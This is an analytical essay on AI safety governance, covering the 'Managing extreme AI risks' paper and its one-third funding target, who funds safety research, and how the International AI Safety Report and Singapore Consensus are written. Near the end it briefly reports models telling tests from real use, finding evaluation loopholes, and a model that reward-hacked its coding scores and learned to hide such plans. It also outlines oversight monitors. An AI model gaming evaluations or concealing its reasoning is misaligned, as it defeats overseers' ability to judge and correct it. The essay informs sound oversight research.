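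Public funders would be easier to check than companies because they usually publish their grants, but their total AI budgets are less clear. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes governments investing in infrastructure, data, talent and models, and anyone checking would have to decide whether a national supercomputer counts as research spending.

"Managing extreme AI risks" does not name an auditor for companies' spending on safety research. The regulators it proposes would monitor model development and supercomputer use, which would help because computing is a large part of the cost of AI research. But they would still have to decide which computing jobs were safety research.

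An earlier OpenAI pledge shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such commitments. In July 2023 the company promised a team working on the control of superintelligent AI a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team rather than company accounts, that the team never received this share.

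### Who the 25 authors were

Nineteen of the authors are computer scientists. Besides Hinton and Bengio, they include people best known for work outside deep learning, such as Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award for the theory of computation, Dawn Song of Berkeley, who is known for computer security, and Philip Torr of Oxford, who works on computer vision. The other six are the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, the public-policy scholar Lan Xue, the political scientist Qiqi Gao, and Acharya, who worked at a policy institute. Kahneman died before publication, and his co-authors added a tribute. Four authors work at Chinese universities.

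A historian and a psychologist have expertise relevant to how institutions and people respond to slow-moving dangers, but no special knowledge of whether an AI system will seek power. The paper rests partly on judgments about such responses, for example in its comparison with climate change. Hadfield, Xue and Gao could discuss regulation from their own research.

The group was still not a random sample of academics who had examined the question afresh. At least seven of the 25 (Russell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel, David Krueger, Sören Mindermann, Jan Brauner and Hadfield) had co-written work on alignment that the *Science* version cites. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people with no earlier stake in the question. This concern applies less to the remaining authors, who make up more than half of the list, but someone must have invited them, and a person who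 disagreed would be unlikely to have accepted.

Several authors declared outside interests. Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy until 2023, and Krueger had been a research director at the UK government's AI taskforce. People who work in the industry have some reason to oppose strict rules for it. Academics in the field, however, would gain if funders met the research funding target.

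### Objections to the target and to the focus on extremes

Bengio and colleagues did not derive the one-third figure. An economist would compare what an extra dollar buys in safety research with what it buys elsewhere, and might arrive at a tenth, a third or a half. Nobody can estimate those returns precisely, though, and one can believe that 1% to 3% is too little without knowing the ideal share. A simple fraction is also easier to campaign for, but it does not show that a funder who gives 20% is giving too little.

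A spending target also doesn't measure results. A company could spend the full third on weak projects and build a dangerous system with the rest. The paper's "if-then" commitments are better in this respect because they tie specific protections to specific capabilities, whatever those protections cost. The two proposals can work together, because a company must fund research to develop the protections it has promised.

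A developer that moves a third of its budget to safety may fall behind rivals that do not, and "Managing extreme AI risks" itself describes companies cutting corners to win a race. This is a strong reason not to rely on goodwill. Regulation could force every developer to spend the same share, but the powers the paper asks governments to take do not include control of research budgets, so the companies would have to choose to spend the money.

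One UK funding round offers some evidence on whether the field has enough trained people to absorb so much money quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and funds research, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project, according to Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*. About 7.5% succeeded. Some of the rejected proposals were no doubt poor, and others were probably old projects with the word "alignment" added, but a shortage of applicants clearly did not limit the programme.

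Bengio and colleagues reject the complaint that attention to extreme risks takes resources from present harms. They say it is "not a question of either/or", since present and future harms often have similar causes and solutions. In another release from the University of Oxford (2024), Brauner said that the AI world was treating safety and ethics "as an afterthought". In their view, the money would come from capabilities work, and researchers on both present harms and extreme risks would gain.

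"Managing extreme AI risks" allows a funder to meet the paper's funding target with research on either misaligned AI systems or fairness, and does not reserve a share for either. The split depends on the funder. Schmidt Sciences, for instance, has set up its programme to favour the study of misaligned AI systems over most research on fairness. Other programmes may cover fairness.

### Where the money came from

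Philanthropic funding is the easiest to count. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, lists the main donors and what they gave. Its compiler warns that the figures are often best guesses from public information and that some money may be counted twice, for example when one fund gives through another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
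| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |

Including the smaller funds, the total is about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026. Those totals overstate the money for research, because donors also pay for policy work and training. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people under the same heading. The figure for Longview is extrapolated from the first half of the year. The $400 million for Coefficient Giving in one year is far above the $205 million that Transformer reported for a period starting in January 2024. Part of the gap may be due to a difference in definition, because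 the compiler counted public grants from two Coefficient funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

Even if the 2026 total is too high by half, giving has grown fast. But the Science paper addressed companies and public funders, while this growth comes mostly from private donors. Coefficient Giving and Longview account for three-quarters of the expected total, and both supported AI safety before the paper appeared. They could be giving more for many reasons, including having more money.

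Much of this money also bypasses universities. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, with Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the main supporters, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support (2026)*. That is close to the value of the Alignment Project's whole first round, which funded about 60 teams.

Government funding is smaller, and some of it came too early to be a result of the *Science* paper. In April 2023, six months before the preprint, the UK put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The Institute's Systemic AI Safety Grants support 20 projects, with up to £200,000 each, on how to protect infrastructure and services from AI-related risks, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The grants fit the paper's call for resilience, but the government first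 announced the programme at the Seoul summit, within days of the paper's publication in *Science*, so officials must have planned it earlier. They could have read the preprint, although resilience was not among its five problems.

The Alignment Project is the larger of the Institute's two programmes. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 it had grown to over £27 million, an average of about £450,000 for each of 60 projects in eight countries. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Canada and Australia. Grant winners can also get computing power and advice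 from the Institute's researchers, which matters to universities that cannot afford large experiments.

The growth may not last. In February the government said a second round would open in the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute now tells applicants in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, had already asked whether spending on safety could keep pace with the industry's growth.

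Companies are the hardest to assess because their payments to outside researchers are visible, but most of their spending on their own safety teams is not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, reported more than $5 million for 11 grantees in December 2025 (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 2025). OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project is worth roughly $7.5 million. In the GPT-4 example above, the target required $50 million of safety spending for a single 2023 model. The outside payments alone are far below that, but the largest developers also have their own safety teams. Without comparable accounts from the companies, outsiders cannot tell what share any of them spends on safety.

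The one-third target does not appear in any public announcement of these programmes. There is no evidence that any company or government adopted it, though a funder could have moved towards it without saying so.

### Do funders cite the documents?

A programme's choice of topics can also show a document's influence. A funder that built a call for proposals around one of the four documents would probably cite that document, because citing famous scientists helps to justify the funding. The table covers four programmes from 2025 and 2026.

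| Programme | Money | Which of the four documents it cites |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, sociotechnical AI safety | Up to six projects, each up to C$70,000 a year for two years | The Report (2025 edition), to define the scope |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Grants of up to $5 million | Unclear: one citation to "Bengio et al., 2024" |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, multi-agent safety | $10 million | None |
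| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Over £27 million | None on the main project page or in the government's announcement |

The Schmidt Sciences agenda cites "Bengio et al., 2024" after a sentence about how little anyone can predict about a model's behaviour in new conditions. This could equally be the Science paper, the interim version of the Report, which came out in the same month, or something else Bengio published that year. Whichever it is, the citation supports a statement of the problem, and the agenda does not present it as the source of its priorities.

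Schmidt Sciences' priorities partly overlap with the paper's nine problems. The foundation wants research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, on whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, and on models that pursue the wrong goal. These match the paper's problems of oversight, evaluating alignment and emerging challenges. The match is poorer elsewhere, because projects only on interpretability have to apply to a separate programme, and the foundation excludes tests of dangerous capabilities that need security clearance or access to dangerous materials.

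Even complete overlap between a funder's list and the paper's would be weak evidence of influence, because the problems were not new. Dan Hendrycks and others had already asked researchers to work on robustness, monitoring and alignment in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper that Bengio and colleagues cite. A programme officer could have assembled much the same list from earlier work without reading the *Science* paper.

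The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, announced in 2026, is more explicit about its sources. It addresses the danger that arises when many AI agents, working for different people, interact. The organisers name three papers that inspired the call, one each from Google DeepMind, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and the Cooperative AI Foundation itself. All three bodies are behind the fund, so they were following their own research programmes. The organisers also acknowledge earlier work by many others, including Krueger and Hadfield, who both co-wrote the *Science* paper but influenced the call through their own specialised papers.

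The Alignment Project is linked to the documents more clearly by the people involved than by any citation. Bengio sits on its advisory board, along with Buck Shlegeris and Zico Kolter, who both took part in the 2025 Singapore Consensus. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is among the grant winners. His advisory seat does not show that he chose the projects or topics. Nor does it show that the documents got him the seat, since a government looking for advice on alignment might well have asked a Turing Award winner anyway. In its announcement, the government refers to a "growing global consensus" that alignment is an urgent technical problem, but names no document that expresses it.

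The Science paper has 232 citations in Scopus, a database of scholarly publications, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where Harari works. That is a lot for a four-page policy article. But the count does not distinguish between work that cites the paper only to say that "experts have warned of extreme risks" and projects that start from one of the nine problems.

The Report has the clearest link to funding. In October 2025 CIFAR, a Canadian organisation that runs the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute, invited applications for projects in the social sciences and humanities. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) focuses on reducing the risks of advanced AI systems and on their social, political, ethical, legal and economic implications, as outlined in the 2025 edition of the Report. The lead researcher had to hold a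 faculty post at a Canadian university and have expertise in a field such as sociology, history, law or philosophy. Topics ranged from the governance of frontier AI to the psychological effects of talking to chatbots.

A historian who wanted this money had good reason to read the Report, or at least to describe her project in its terms, even if she had never thought of her work as AI safety. The citation could therefore have affected what some academics proposed to study, and no one can show even that for the other programmes. But CIFAR also welcomed topics it had not listed, and originality and potential impact on society together counted for 60% of the marks. CIFAR took its specific priorities, such as synthetic content and alignment, from the Canadian institute.

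CIFAR would spend only C$840,000 if it funded all six projects in full for two years. Canada already had close ties to the Report before the call, since the Report's chair works in Montreal and holds a CIFAR research chair. Canadian officials would probably have funded some research of this kind without the Report, but they might have had to write their own account of what AI safety covers.

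## How is the International AI Safety Report written, and what does agreement in it mean?

CIFAR could define its grant programme by pointing to the Report because governments at the Bletchley Park summit had already called for a common reference on AI risk. The UK, as host, asked Bengio to lead the work. It is also providing the secretariat, which handles administration, until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home (UK government, 2025).

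### From a summit promise to a second edition

The project began as the "State of Science" report, and the UK government launched an interim version in May 2024 (UK government, 2024). According to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), 75 experts worked for six months to have the interim text ready for the Seoul summit. They limited it to general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

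The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the next summit, in Paris. Its 96 contributors had finished writing on 5 December 2024. In the weeks before publication, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had far better test results than any earlier model. Bengio (2025) added a note to *International AI Safety Report* under his own name, warning that AI had gained capabilities since the text was finished. He wrote that o3 had succeeded on a reasoning test that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach.

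The team then began publishing shorter Key Updates between editions. The October update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and a second update followed in November. The October team argued that the field was moving too fast for one report a year, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The 220-page second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, two weeks before a summit in Delhi, and still appears to be the latest. Bengio also co-chairs a United Nations panel that published a separate preliminary report in July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

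| | Interim report | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
| Experts | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Who nominated the advisory panel | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| Companies that reviewed drafts | None | 14 | 18 |
| Section for differing views | Two notes from one panel member | None in the contents list | None in the contents list |
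| Disclaimer about contributors' views | The text "does not represent" them | The text "does not represent" them | The text "does not necessarily represent" them |

### How a draft becomes the Report

Bengio and colleagues planned the second edition from February to July 2025. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who had worked on the first edition, advised Bengio during this period. Lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl then ran a team of over 30, with a leader for each of the three chapters. The team covered evidence published before December 2025.

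Specialists from outside the team read the early drafts. The lead writers then assembled a single draft and sent it to three groups: the Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by governments and international organisations; 24 senior advisers, including Hinton, Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu; and companies and civil-society organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Royal Society. The writers, the chapter leads and Bengio considered all the comments and adopted them "where appropriate".

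For the interim report, Bengio excluded input from the private sector to avoid conflicts of interest, although Japan's nominee to the panel worked at Sony. He then invited companies to submit evidence, arguing that they had driven the recent advances and also did research on risk. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have reviewed both full editions, and OpenAI reviewed the second. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the reviewers in 2025, is not on the 2026 list.

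AI companies know things about their models that academics cannot find out, but they also have a reason to want their safeguards described favorably. The Report names its reviewers but does not publish their comments, so readers cannot tell what changes any company requested. Readers can see how much of the evidence comes from industry, because the reference lists put an asterisk beside any work published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half its authors at one.

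### Who decides when they disagree

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure, which dates from February 2024. The Chair appoints the writers and senior advisers and has the final say on scope, content and exact wording.

When members of the advisory panel object to a passage, the Chair and the secretariat first look for wording that everyone can accept. If they fail, the Chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Under the rules, only panel members have this right. A senior adviser who still disagrees can resign or publish a criticism elsewhere.

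The UK government wrote these rules for the interim report and the first edition, and they call for a review before any later edition. In July 2025, with the second edition under way, the government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page still linked to the same document, and its change log listed only new panel members. The right to a printed objection therefore probably still applied, but nobody has published separate rules for the 2026 edition.

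Bengio's power as Chair matters more because he has taken a public position. He signed the Statement before governments chose him, and while chairing the Report he published the Science paper, which calls for strict regulation and much more money for safety. Even in good faith, he could pick writers who see the evidence as he does and settle close arguments in the direction he already leans. His choice of advisers counts against this suspicion, since Narayanan, who had publicly criticised the Statement, was a senior adviser to the interim report and both full editions. But under the rules, advisers can only try to persuade the Chair.

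### One dissenter

The interim report has a page headed "Differing views" with two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, who was Ireland's nominee. In the first, he called the report's general tone "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the report described the future of AI as open, but he thought its language could give the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take the report less seriously.

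In his second note, he asked that later editions assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the way people get information, and that they describe regulations that might help as well as technical fixes. He also wanted them to discuss assessing the effects on human rights before anyone builds or deploys a system, and called the lack of this discussion a significant omission.

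Neither note disputes a finding. Seoighe objected to the emphasis and the omissions, which an expert can do while accepting every sentence. The first edition opens more positively, with a new line near the start saying that AI, in most of its uses, helps people and organisations to be more effective. This addresses his first complaint, though nobody has said that he prompted it. He was still on the panel for that edition.

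Neither of the two full editions lists a section for differing views in its table of contents. The rules also allow dissent in a footnote, so this does not prove that every member was satisfied. Some members who stayed quiet probably got the changes they wanted, and others may not have had time to read several hundred pages closely. An official who publishes an objection also risks embarrassing the government that nominated her. One of the 32 panel members in 2024 is on record, and the silence of the other 31 is weak evidence of what they thought.

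In both the interim report and the first edition, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". In the second edition, they wrote that they "differ on some points". The milder wording may mean that their views had moved closer together, or only that the writers wanted a smoother introduction.

### What a name on it means

According to the first two disclaimers, the text does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or the governments behind it. This follows from how the contributors divided the work. An economist who advises on the labour-market section has no special knowledge of virology, and being listed as a contributor does not mean she endorses the pages on biological weapons. A writer who drafts two sections does not have to defend the other fifteen. The 2026 disclaimer adds the word "necessarily", which allows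 for contributors who do agree with all of it.

Members of the advisory panel, who give only technical feedback, commit themselves to even less. But according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership page, they are also expected to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". This suggests that governments wanted them to promote the report as well as review it.

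The Report's publicity suggests more government agreement than its disclaimers do. According to the Office of the Chair's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the panel "backed" the second edition. In 2024 the UK government introduced the interim version as research "supported by over 30 nations". A letter to the MP Chi Onwurah, deposited in the UK Parliament, presents the first edition as an international effort "to agree on the state of science". Someone who read only these announcements could easily believe that 30 governments had accepted the Report's findings, but each government only had to nominate a person and let that person comment.

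The 2024 rules require neutrality on policy, which the writers mostly respect by describing what a measure can and cannot do. Occasionally they come close to recommending policy. In the interim report's conclusion, they invoke the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that serious possible harm justifies action before the proof is complete. They wrote that this principle implied "an urgent need to broker consensus and to put resources into understanding" the risks. That amounts to asking for research money, though far more gently than the Science paper did in the same month.

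When Bengio wants to go further than the report, he speaks as an AI researcher rather than as its Chair. In the launch interview with Transformer, he spoke as Chair about how far risk management lagged behind capabilities, and said the next step was up to policymakers. Then, speaking as an AI researcher, he argued that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement and compared it to the management of nuclear risks.

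### A passage on loss of control

The Report's contributing researchers disagree sharply about whether people could lose control of AI, so that question is a good example of how the writers handle disagreement.

The interim report says that society might lose control as AI advances, and that researchers debate how likely this is. It attributes the debate to experts' different expectations about what society will do about the risks, how well those measures will work, and how fast capabilities will grow.

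Suppose two experts accept the same evidence and agree that there is a 20% chance that somebody will build a system capable of escaping human control within ten years. One thinks laws and technical safeguards would have a 50% chance of failing, so she puts the chance of disaster at 10%. The other puts the chance of failure at 2% and the chance of disaster at 0.4%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 25, and more research on AI models would not bring them closer, because they disagree about institutions.

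The executive summary of the second edition defines loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". It says current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. As evidence, it reports that over the previous year models more often distinguished test settings from real use and found loopholes in evaluations, so developers might miss a dangerous capability before release.

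A sceptic can accept the summary's statement that the systems of 2025 could not escape control, and a worried researcher can accept that they were getting closer. Both can accept the findings about tests, which rest on experiments. But the passage gives no probability and omits the disagreement explained in the 2024 report, although the summary does mention that economists disagree about how many jobs AI will destroy. The full section on loss of control has eight pages in which to discuss the disagreement, but ministers and journalists are more likely to read the summary.

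The explanation dropped from the newer passage would have been useful to readers. The 2024 rules require the writers to acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement", and the interim passage did this better than the newer one. But the newer passage makes a claim that readers can check. They can look up whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and a later edition can report whether this behaviour has become more common.

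### A passage on capabilities by 2030

The writers had the same difficulty with forecasts. In 2024 they reported that some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. Policymakers who read this learned that experts disagreed, but not what to watch for.

For the second edition, the team used scenarios from the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 range from stagnation to accelerating AI progress. The executive summary condenses them into three possibilities. Progress could slow or level off, for example because developers run short of data or energy. It could also continue at the current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed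 up AI research.

Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If that length kept tripling every year for four more years, it would reach about 40 hours, a full working week, by the end of 2029. This rough estimate fits the edition's projection that, at the current pace, AI could complete well-defined software tasks lasting several days by 2030. If progress stopped, the figure would stay at half an hour. If AI systems took over much of AI research, a week could be a large underestimate.

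All the contributors can endorse such a list because it includes all their forecasts. But it is weak as a finding, since nothing that happens by 2030 could show it to be wrong. Elsewhere the writers go slightly further, judging that current trends are "consistent with continued improvement" and writing in the introduction that most experts expect AI to go on improving. A sceptic who expects a plateau can still sign the edition, though it places her in the minority.

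A press release can also describe the same evidence quite differently. The one for the second edition says that AI became able to complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours", while the text of the Report gives half an hour. Both can be true, probably because the press release counts tasks that agents sometimes complete, while the Report counts those they complete reliably. The half-hour figure is the better one to quote for what over 100 experts let stand.

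### The comparison with the climate panel

The UK modelled the project partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. A UK government press release from early 2024 says best practice in initiatives such as the IPCC inspired the Report's principles. Scientists on both projects review existing research instead of doing new experiments, and they avoid telling governments what to do.

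The International AI Safety Report differs from IPCC reports mainly in who approves the wording. IPCC scientists write long chapters and a short Summary for Policymakers. Delegates from the member governments then go through the summary line by line, often for a week or more, and adopt a sentence only once no government objects. The scientists attend and can refuse any wording that the chapters do not support. Governments accept the long chapters without this line-by-line editing.

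Governments' nominees send in comments on the AI Report, and Bengio and the writers make the changes they find convincing before it is published. Suppose instead that governments had to agree on every sentence, including the one saying that current systems cannot escape control but are improving in relevant areas. A government with a large AI industry might want to delete the second half, while another might want to add a warning about the next five years. They would have to bargain until they found wording both could accept, and afterwards neither could easily claim that it had never agreed.

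Bengio said it mattered to him that the UK had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. This independence also lets them work faster. The contributors finished the first full edition about 14 months after the Bletchley summit, while a full IPCC assessment takes more than five years. That would be far too slow for AI, where a report went out of date in eight weeks. The drawback is that governments don't commit to the findings. Their approval would not make the findings more accurate, but it would stop ministers from treating them as merely the opinion of Bengio's team.

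The IPCC also defines its terms numerically, so "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. The AI Report uses ordinary phrases such as "plausible" and "some experts", which readers may interpret quite differently. This is partly because climate scientists can draw on decades of peer-reviewed measurements, while AI research moves so quickly that the Report's rules accept high-quality sources without peer review. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the scientists' replies, whereas the AI Report names its reviewers but doesn't include their comments.

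### Why the United States is missing

Saif Khan, an official at the US Department of Commerce, represented the United States on the panel for the interim report and the first edition. In July 2025, under the Trump administration, the country still had a member, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. The panel still had 30 countries in the Key Update of October 2025, but 29 in the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The United States was no longer on the panel, but all the other countries from the first edition, including China, had stayed.

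When the edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version, and said that the wider the global consensus, the better. The Commerce Department did not answer a request for comment, so it is not publicly known whether the US objected to something in the text. The country had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before, which suggests a general retreat from international bodies. Two weeks after the release, at the Delhi summit, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the US would "totally reject global governance of AI" (Common Dreams, *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit, Trump Admin Opposes Global AI Guardrails*, 2026). He was talking about regulation, which the Report neither imposes nor asks for.

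If American officials had disliked a particular finding, they could have tried to have their objection printed, as Seoighe did. They withdrew instead, which is some evidence that they did not want to be associated with the report, whatever it said. The evidence is weak because they may have feared that a printed objection would look like consent to the rest.

The United States' refusal did not change the text, because the Chair needs no country's approval. Panel members formally only comment, so a government has little to lose by staying on the list. The United States still withheld its name, and Bengio spoke of signing, so both treated a place on the panel as a form of support. The list of 29 countries that stayed is therefore a little more informative than the disclaimer implies, though mainly about diplomacy.

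### What the second edition left out

For the second edition, after what he called extensive consultation, Bengio narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The second edition omits the first's sections on bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Judging by the page numbers, those four sections took up nearly 30 pages, and the one on the environment was slightly longer than the one on loss of control. The second edition also omits the sections on market concentration and the global divide in AI research. It adds a section on human autonomy, which covers the effects of AI on people's critical thinking and their attachment to chatbot companions.

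Coverage of fairness had been shrinking for some time. The interim report had a section on bias and a longer one on technical ways to make AI systems fairer, which discussed whether fairness is achievable at all. The first edition kept only the section on bias. Seoighe asked in 2024 for more about rights and society, but the editions since then have moved away from his request.

Bengio and colleagues justify the change by citing the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the 2023 summit and which says that particular safety risks arise at the frontier. They acknowledge that the declaration also mentions human rights, fairness and privacy, and add that the UN panel will cover the broader effects. Their main argument is that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting before the evidence is in may lead to useless or harmful measures, while waiting may leave people exposed.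 They argue that a careful summary of the evidence helps most where understanding is weakest, which they think is at the frontier.

But dropping the better-documented harms arguably removed the part of the Report where experts could most easily have agreed on facts. There is far more evidence on biased algorithms than on AI systems that escape control, and the Report says it had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for some of the emerging risks. A government that wants to know about both kinds of risk now has to read two reports by different groups, and may give more weight to whichever arrives first.

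The narrower scope also left the second edition without a section on the concentration of power. But the foreword, by the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, whose country hosted the Delhi summit, praises the edition for reviewing that subject. The first edition had five pages on market concentration. Bengio, who chaired both editions, told Transformer at the launch of the second that people pay too little attention to the use of AI to build monopolies or entrench politicians.

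The change also affects what a contributor's name means. A researcher could help with the first edition, in 2025, because she cared about discrimination and wanted governments to read eight good pages on it. That reason was gone in 2026, and the people who stayed had at least agreed that frontier AI deserves its own report. Applicants for CIFAR's social-science grants had to fit their projects to the 2025 edition, and they could point to its sections on bias or copyright. If the call had come out a few months later and cited the second edition, a historian of discrimination would have had a much harder time finding her subject in it.

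## How were the Singapore Consensus priorities chosen?

The Report describes what researchers know about a risk, but it doesn't identify which problem to work on next. The Singapore Consensus lists such problems. Singapore's government hosted the meetings for both editions, and staff of its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which promotes and regulates the country's digital industries, helped coordinate the writing.

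### The 2025 draft and the meeting

The organisers had a draft before the participants met. The planning committee had eight members, including Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Six of the eight had co-written the Science paper. Song and colleagues took their material from the 2025 edition of the Report and 13 other documents. These included research agendas from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, academic surveys of unsolved problems, and the Science paper itself.

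The process therefore favored problems that somebody had already written about. A topic that appeared in several of the sources was very likely to reach the draft, but one missing from all of them could enter only if a committee member or participant suggested it.

The committee sent the draft to all the participants, and more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it in Singapore on 26 April 2025. The writers revised it several times in response to written and spoken comments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the notice in which Singapore's AI safety institute announced the result, is dated 8 May, 12 days after the meeting. If all the participants had spent eight hours in one room, each would have had less than five minutes to speak, so most of the detailed criticism probably came in writing.

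The organisers also wanted to show that agreement existed. Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that the Paris summit had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and he praised Singapore's government for replying that they do. The organisers' page, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, also lists demonstrating "substantial consensus" as an aim of the document. Organisers with that aim have little reason to look for disagreement.

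### Agreement without a vote

Neither edition describes a vote, a score for each topic, or a way for participants to record an objection. At Asilomar in 2017, by contrast, a principle needed the support of 90% of participants, and the Report's rules let members of its advisory panel add a dissenting note. In the conclusion of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues admit that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research, but they don't say who disagreed or about what.

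Song and colleagues describe their text as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". Without a vote, readers can conclude only that nobody objected strongly enough to get a topic removed. Suppose a draft lists 20 topics and each of 100 participants thinks four of them are a waste of time. The average topic then has 20 doubters. A participant loses nothing by leaving a doubtful topic on the list, and asking the writers to delete it may offend a colleague who works on it. Participants whose own topics are missing have good reason to ask for them to be added. The comments will therefore tend to make the list longer, and all 100 people can accept the final version despite their doubts.

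This kind of agreement still has some value when competitors are involved. The 2025 edition includes research on computer chips that could report who is running what, or block a job that fails an authentication check. The topic stayed in even though staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta took part, and their employers might not welcome such chips. The staff contributed as individuals, however, and could want engineers to study a mechanism without wanting their own companies to install it.

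Readers also cannot tell how many participants shared the writers' enthusiasm for particular approaches. The 2025 edition has a section on "guaranteed safety by design", which means building AI systems with a proof, or a known probability, that they will behave as specified. The section's main source is a paper that Bengio, Russell and Tegmark co-wrote. The edition also recommends "Scientist AI", Bengio's proposal for a system without goals of its own that would check the actions of other systems. Another recommendation is a method of measuring oversight that Tegmark's group at MIT had just published. A committee of leading researchers can hardly avoid citing its own members, and the ideas may well deserve their place, but a vote would have shown whether the other participants agreed.

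### Three areas and a modest glossary

The 2025 edition divides technical research on general-purpose AI into three areas. One of them, risk assessment, estimates how severe and how likely a harm is. One of its problems is measuring how much an AI model helps an attacker. In an "uplift study", researchers give the same task to people with and without access to the model and compare the results. If 10 of 100 volunteers can plan a cyberattack without the model and 15 of 100 can do it with the model, the uplift is five percentage points. Such a result is hard to apply to real attackers, who may be more skilled and patient than volunteers.

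Development covers making a system, from deciding how it should behave to checking that it does. One problem in this area is "reward hacking", where a system scores well without doing what its makers wanted. Song and colleagues describe a model that exploited weaknesses in how its programming work was scored and wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them instead. To solve this, researchers have to find a way to state the goal without loopholes, or a way to train the system that does not reward concealment.

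Control means monitoring a system after its developers have built it and intervening when necessary. A central problem is scalable oversight. To supervise a strong model, people might use a trusted weaker model to check its actions, or have two strong models argue against each other in front of a judge. Song and colleagues suggest combining several such methods and estimating their joint chance of success. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, together they will miss only 1%. If they share blind spots, the second may add nothing, and together they could still miss 10%.

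Song and colleagues point out that the areas overlap. For example, a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons belongs under control if "the system" means only the language model, but under development if "the system" includes the filter.

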